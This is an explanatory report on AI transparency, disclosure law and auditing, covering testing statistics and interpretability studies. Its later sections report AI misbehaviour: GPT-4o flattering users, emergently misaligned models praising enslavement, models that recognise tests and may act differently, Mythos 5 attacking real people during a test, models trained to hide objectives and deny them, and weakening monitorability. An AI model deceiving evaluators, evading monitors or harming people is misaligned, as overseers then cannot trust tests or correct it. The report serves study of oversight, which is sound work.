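*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item a company disclosed adequately. Of these items, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. None covers why a model gives a particular answer, so the index mostly measures disclosure of things that a developer knows or could find out.

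The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta fell in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

The fall from 58 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new items, kept only 9 unchanged and made many of the others stricter. In earlier editions, a company earned a point for a vague statement that its model can generate text, but it must now state which abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 index also includes four companies for the first time, all with low scores, and without them the average would be about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21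 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

Companies say the least about the data and computing power used in training, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources.

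No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the questions it uses to test the model, although this affects the meaning of every published score. Suppose that a fifth of a test's questions were in the training data and the model gets all of those right, but answers only 60 per cent of the others correctly. Its published score is then:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

The score overstates the model's performance on new questions by 8 percentage points. Someone who sees only the answers would find this hard to detect, but the developer could search its own files.

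IBM's score is the best evidence that companies choose to withhold much of the missing knowledge, since it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM probably loses less by disclosing it than other companies would, because it sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness, and its models are not among the most capable.

Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent search too. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 items. The researchers still had to check its findings, because it also returned material that only looked relevant.

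### What an auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions depend on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) compares several levels of access.

An auditor with black-box access can only write prompts and read the model's answers. This is enough to measure an error rate, compare how the model treats different groups of people, or find a jailbreak by trial and error, but not to show that no jailbreaks remain.

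An auditor with white-box access can also examine and change the model's internals. The auditor can use the weights to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, or briefly retrain a copy of the model. If the copy then gives instructions for making a weapon that the model previously refused to give, the developer's safety training had hidden the ability without removing it. The auditor can also use interpretability methods, as far as they work.

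Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, code, training data and internal test results, which interviews with staff can supplement. Such material lets an auditor check whether test questions were in the training data, or whether the company ran ten tests and published the best three. This access matters most for Kroll's argument, and it requires no understanding of the weights.

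A developer may object that white-box access makes theft of the weights more likely. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work at the company's offices, or run their analyses through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the company's computers. A developer would find it harder to cite security as a reason for withholding documents, since it can remove details that would help an attacker.

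Outside researchers who have no agreement with a company also risk losing their accounts or being sued if they try to break its safeguards. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith. The index now gives a point to companies that disclose their policy on this.

### Disclosure law in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check what they say.

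*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The law's main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of companies under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

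These companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model escaping its developer's or user's control. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models.

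A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million. But the law does not say how much risk is too much, so a company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising little. Companies may also remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each removal as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds as California's law and much of the same wording (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). But developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a second violation can cost $3 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's Department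 of Financial Services can make further reporting rules. Large developers must fund the office. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act covers many more models. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists the duties that have applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

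The act adds duties for the most advanced models, which it says pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to meet these duties, and the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

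The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that California makes companies publish information that the EU's AI Act makes them give to regulators instead. Regulators can see details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, but the public then has to trust them to act on those details.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
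| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

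For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1 million per violation.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its documents. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against a "covered employee" who warns the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group.

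California's general labour law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, so "illusion" is too strong. But it doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that a model was hiding its reasoning might have no violation to report.

The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but New York's labour law already protects workers in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

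### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026 there seem to have been no lawsuits under SB 53 and no fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

Since that date the EU's AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). In serious cases it can ask for a model to be withdrawn. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. But the office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if these fail. The dialogues may get information from companies faster than a legal dispute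 would, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a quiet dialogue has achieved anything.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not apply to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. Under the law's definitions, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it is aimed at the developer's own controls, markedly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The state may therefore not hear about the failures that come before a disaster.

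### What disclosure cannot reveal

A company cannot disclose what it does not know. Tran accepts that even full access to a model's weights may not show what caused a particular output. If OpenAI had published all its documents about ChatGPT, Holmen would still not have learned why ChatGPT generated text calling him a murderer.

Some information is missing because nobody wrote it down. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university's AI agent that was meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but they made no official record because no rule required one and it was nobody's job to track such events. August says most organisations she audits have no such records. A duty to keep records would have helped,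 but a duty to disclose would have produced nothing, because the university was not hiding anything. This supports Kroll, who wants organisations to write down their decisions and tests before anyone asks for them.

Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that tests a model thoroughly may find a danger it then has to report, while one that tests superficially can honestly say it found nothing. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The law requires large developers to assess these risks, but leaves them to decide how. The EU's code gives more detailed instructions for testing.

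Companies can disclose the limits of their knowledge, and this can be useful. In 2025, several developers warned about biological weapons without explaining how their models worked, and the warnings still gave governments a reason to act.

### Who reads the reports

Information is of little use to a regulator that lacks the staff to assess it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. California sends its incident reports to an agency that usually prepares for earthquakes and wildfires.

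Governments also compete with AI companies for people who understand the subject. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's emergency office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. New York's decision to charge developers for the cost of oversight partly addresses this, although money alone may not attract enough experts.

### Who sets the tests

The most serious weakness of disclosure is that a company can choose the tests, run them and decide whether its model has passed. It can report every result truthfully and still mislead if it ran only tests it expected the model to do well on. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but often reveal too little for others to repeat them, and only some let outsiders test their models before release.

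Abiri also argues that bodies like Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but do not justify its power to set the rules. Similarly, SB 53 can hold an AI company to its own safety framework, but the public has no part in writing that framework.

People who think companies are withholding knowledge argue that independent auditors should have a legal right of access. August wants developers to register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a legal deadline, and wants independent audits to cover the environments where companies test their models as well as the products they release. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement to address opposition to the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. The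 final law requires companies to describe any use of outside evaluators, but not to use them.

An outside auditor may hesitate to report bad news if the developer chooses and pays them, as accountants have sometimes done. The EU avoids part of this problem by allowing the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts, but whoever does the evaluation needs to know what to look for.

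The attack on Hugging Face nevertheless shows what independent access might add. August writes that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew. An auditor with a right to see the test environment and its logs might have noticed the same signs, and could have reported them without OpenAI's permission.

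## Whether outside testing can replace knowledge of the inside

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it from the outside by judging what it produces. They don't need a theory of how the weights lead to an answer, and much of their work needs no documents from the company. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on such tests. Amodei's scan would need them too, because developers could confirm its findings only by watching what the model does. Outside testing works very well for some systems, but the conditions that make it work there are often missing for generative AI.

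### What a clean record proves

A model that passes every test may still fail sometimes. After n tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and also apply it to drug trials. The 3 comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is nearly −p when p is small.

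Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and finds no failure. It can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate at that limit would mean:

0.0003 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000 failures a day

The true number of failures a day could be far lower, even zero, but 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out 300,000. The developer would need three billion clean tests to bring that limit down to one failure a day.

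Whether a low failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure could do. If a hospital checks 10,000 summaries of patient records and finds no missing allergy, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 200 summaries a day, it could expect at most about one such error every two and a half weeks, which may be better than its doctors manage. The same test result would not be enough for a system that might give out instructions for a weapon, because even one usable set would be a disaster.

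The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble what people will ask, and that the checker notices every failure. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each in 100 wordings, the model may treat all versions of a question alike. If so, the effective n is closer to 100, and the limit rises from 0.03 to 3 per cent.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this arithmetic to driverless cars for RAND, an American research organisation. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a company would need to drive them this far without a death:

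3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, one company has almost exactly that many miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly by running a taxi service on public streets. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, and reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone. Its rates imply roughly these totals:

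| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3, at the national rate | too few miles to judge |

Injury rates are easier to compare than death rates because injuries are more common. As a rule of thumb, a count of random events varies by about its own square root. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, give or take 32, so luck cannot explain Waymo's total of 180. Human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths, give or take nearly two. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of no more than one death. For this reason, Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

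The 82 per cent figure depends partly on an adjustment. Police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at about 74 per cent.

Outside researchers have checked the general result, which they can do because companies must report such crashes to the US road safety regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). That was 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Waymo's own, more recent figures,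 its cars had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, but the two studies count different kinds of crash.

Nobody needed to interpret the software to reach these results. Crashes are hard to miss, everyone agrees that they are bad, and miles are a natural unit for comparing drivers. Driving a taxi is also a single task. But the evidence covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles to judge.

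The method also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini points out about the RAND calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's software changes, and the company pools the miles from many versions. This matters less for injuries than for deaths. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, the cars would have about 27 over 20 million miles instead of 13, enough for the company to notice, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week. A new version that doubled the risk of death could go unnoticed for years.

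Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe to release, rather than relying on its crash record. A safety case is a documented argument of the kind that Kroll recommends, and Waymo's draws on simulations and knowledge of how the system works. So even where outside testing works best, the company that knows the system combines such testing with other evidence.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

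Companies cannot run billions of tests on a language model before release, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to learn more from each test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Testers usually ask a question once and record a pass or a failure. But models choose their words partly at random, so a question that a model refuses to answer 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". Two questions with probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will almost certainly both pass an ordinary test, although the first is far more dangerous.

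Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as testers try more questions. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. Then, approximately:

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The testers estimate the constants C and k from the ten most dangerous questions they have tried. According to the formula, −ln Q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

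Suppose one question in 100 has a probability above one in a million of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so it falls by a third when the questions are ten times rarer. Reducing it by another third gives 6.1, which means that one question in 10,000 should have a probability above about one in 460. A further reduction by a third gives 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 questions should produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. The testers can therefore predict that users will get a harmful answer, even though they may never have seen one themselves.

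Measuring a probability of one in a million by asking the question repeatedly would take far too long. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead had the model compute the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single calculation. This requires less than full access to the weights, but more access than a chatbot user has.

One forecasting method uses a small set of test questions to predict the worst result in a much larger set. Researchers tested it on Anthropic's models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts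 are more dangerous than high ones because they reassure developers who should be worried.

The researchers also tried to predict when a model would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the background instructions that assign the model a job, such as sales or medical assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent with real tools.

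Many small risks can also add up. If m questions each have a probability p of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer each time it is asked a question, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 independent attempts is more than 99.99 per cent. A determined group could therefore get harmful information from a model even if no single question reliably produced it.

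The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many questions as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for the billions of queries that models receive, but they could not check this. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, whose past questions a company can study, but not for attackers, who change their approach until something works. Above all, the testers must decide in advance which behaviour to measure.

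### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could put users' mental health at risk.

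The update had done well on OpenAI's sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general conversation. It had also passed the company's main safety tests, which mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the problem of flattery for some time, but the company had no specific test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the measured results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

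More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The rule of three applies to failures too rare for testers to have seen, but the flattery was common. A few dozen well-chosen conversations would probably have revealed it. The trial with users may even have made the fault look like a success, since people tend to like praise. OpenAI thinks a similar effect helped cause the problem. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and these ratings can favour agreeable answers.

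When ChatGPT praises a user's bad decision, the user may be pleased with the conversation, rate it highly and never report it. Nobody can therefore count such harms the way insurers count car crashes.

The same episode also offers some support for governing AI by its effects. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday, from watching how people used it, that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, without needing to examine the weights. Examining them before release might not have helped either, because researchers would still have had to think of looking for flattery. OpenAI later added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

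### Broad effects of narrow training

Testing only what a developer has just changed may miss problems elsewhere, because training a model on one task can alter its behavior on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; revised version later published in *Nature*), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice.

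About 20 per cent of the answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, meaning that they showed aims or behaviour the developer did not intend. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the share was about 6 per cent. The version in *Nature* reports shares of up to about half for some models.

The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a class about security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that neither produced the effect. The second result is more surprising, because the requested code had the same kind of flaws as the code that did produce it. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the answer deceived the user. A reviewer who read only the code in the two sets of insecure code would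 have had little chance of predicting that only one would produce a hostile model.

Ordinary testing can catch a fault as common as this. If 6 per cent of answers are misaligned, 50 independent questions will miss the fault only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

But someone has to think of asking those questions. A company that had trained a model to write better programs would naturally test how well it programs. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular signal, so tests without the signal would have missed it.

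Researchers have proposed more than one explanation. A group at OpenAI found that an internal pattern linked to villainous characters became more active in the misaligned models. On this account, the training taught the model to play a different sort of character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead interprets the result as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Both explanations could be partly right.

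The OpenAI group also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. But a developer will use this fix only after noticing the problem, and must then rely on further tests to judge whether it has worked. Until developers can predict such side effects, they have to repeat a broad set of tests after every round of training, however narrow.

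### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, makes this assumption doubtful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's research body the AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on pre-release tests of models. In 96 per cent of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

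The 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly when nobody is testing it. Testers need to know whether the model can distinguish tests from real use and whether it then acts differently, and the figure measures neither. A model can consider the possibility of a test and decide that the situation is real, or decide that it is in a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway. If it suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, the suspicion does not help it tell the two apart.

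In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model. Anthropic reported that these signs were connected to a specific choice the model made in 43 per cent of the audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no information about the direction or size of the effect on those choices. A model that suspects a test might take more care, or it might take less because it thinks nothing is at stake.

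The rule of three gives an idea of how much could be lost. Assume the worst, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, never suspects one in real use, and suspects one in 96 per cent of tests. Only 400 of 10,000 clean tests would then carry any information about its real behaviour. The limit on its failure rate would be:

3/400 = 0.75 per cent

At a billion uses a day, that is 7.5 million possible failures instead of 300,000. If awareness of being tested doesn't change the model's behaviour, all 10,000 tests count and the original limit stands. Any real model probably falls between these cases, but testers can't tell where unless they can measure the effect of awareness.

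A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by planting malicious code in software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

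This weakens the excuse that a model behaved badly in a test only because it knew the situation was not real. A model that attacks people because it wrongly believes they are imaginary is dangerous whatever its intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust if the model may have recognised the test. In AISI's tests, two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. AISI would not conclude that they never would, partly because it could not rule out that they had recognised the tests and behaved differently as a result.

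The problem is smaller for tests of what a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice computer system has shown that it can, even if it knew the system was fake. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, since the model might not have tried. AISI says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem.

#### Testing under real conditions

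Products have been designed to detect tests before. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the higher emissions in normal driving by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect a test. They were still testing from the outside, without reading the software.

AI companies can do something similar by monitoring models in ordinary use and comparing the results with their tests. If an agent deletes files without permission in one of 10,000 tests but in one of 100 real tasks, the tests are misleading, even if nobody knows why. Monitoring also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery of users. But it finds harm only after the harm has begun, which is acceptable for flattery but not when a model could help someone engineer a virus.

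Monitoring may also be getting less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so it depends on the agent leaving a usable record. If so, companies would be losing a check on models in use just as tests before release become less informative. Bengio and colleagues wrote earlier in 2026 that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*).

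Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, concludes that testers need to see more than a model's outputs. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that outside tests have been valuable for a first assessment. It focuses on deception and other behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Test results for such behaviour are distorted most when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for, but its argument does not depend on that.

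Rost (2026) is more pessimistic in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary promises. He thinks a court order to disclose the method could remove the opacity of a program like COMPAS, because anyone with statistical training could then assess it. But he argues that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve the problem for models that recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. His ratings are one person's judgements of six cases, and he says the arrangements for the most capable systems may look weak because of bad design rather than the systems' capability.

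An auditor who has a model's weights can do things that no outside tester can, such as briefly retraining a copy to see whether a hidden ability returns. But Rost is right that handing over the weights does not explain them. To learn whether the model's good behaviour depends on an internal representation that it is being tested, the auditor would also need to find that representation and change it.

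## Whether research on model internals can help overseers in time

Researchers can already find a pattern inside a model, change it and watch what the model does, at least for simple questions such as how it works out the capital of Texas. They have had less success with the questions that matter most to overseers, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, and models keep improving in the meantime.

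### From Dallas to Austin

As a model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. The activations change with every token, while the model's weights stay the same after training. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name.

The simplest thing to examine is a single neuron, which produces one of these numbers. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's researchers could interpret some neurons in language models immediately, but that most seemed to respond to many unrelated words and concepts. He attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations as a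 combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very long list. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

Amodei illustrates how a model's steps can be traced with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature, which activates a Texas feature through a circuit (a group of linked features) that represents one place being inside another. The Texas feature and a "capital" feature then activate an Austin feature. Neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas, so the trace shows a step that nobody could see from the outside.

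A trace like this could be plausible but wrong, so researchers test it by changing a pattern and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and could also change the model's answer by altering them.

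Explanations that have not passed such a test deserve little trust. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the scans found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

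Even a well-tested trace of a model's computation covers only one prompt. An auditor who knows how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas cannot tell from that whether the model would deceive its developer.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a more worrying problem, a hidden objective. They trained a model to seek high marks from the scoring models that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse. The model was first trained on invented documents about flaws in scoring models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

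Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it, using sparse autoencoders, cleverly worded prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed.

This was a success for auditing, but it is weak evidence of what interpretability can do alone. The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so nobody can tell which it needed more. There were also only four teams, so if one was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the company's earlier experiments with this model, interpretability tools worked by helping an auditor trace odd behaviour back to the documents that caused it.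 A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents.

### AuditBench

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gives less encouraging results for interpretability. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave them 56 models.

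The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them examined the target model's internals. Each questioned the target in an unusual way, using many varied prompts written by a helper model. One method made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users it invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

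Tools that examined the models' internals raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the more effective training against confession. One tool increased a pattern associated with honesty, and the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

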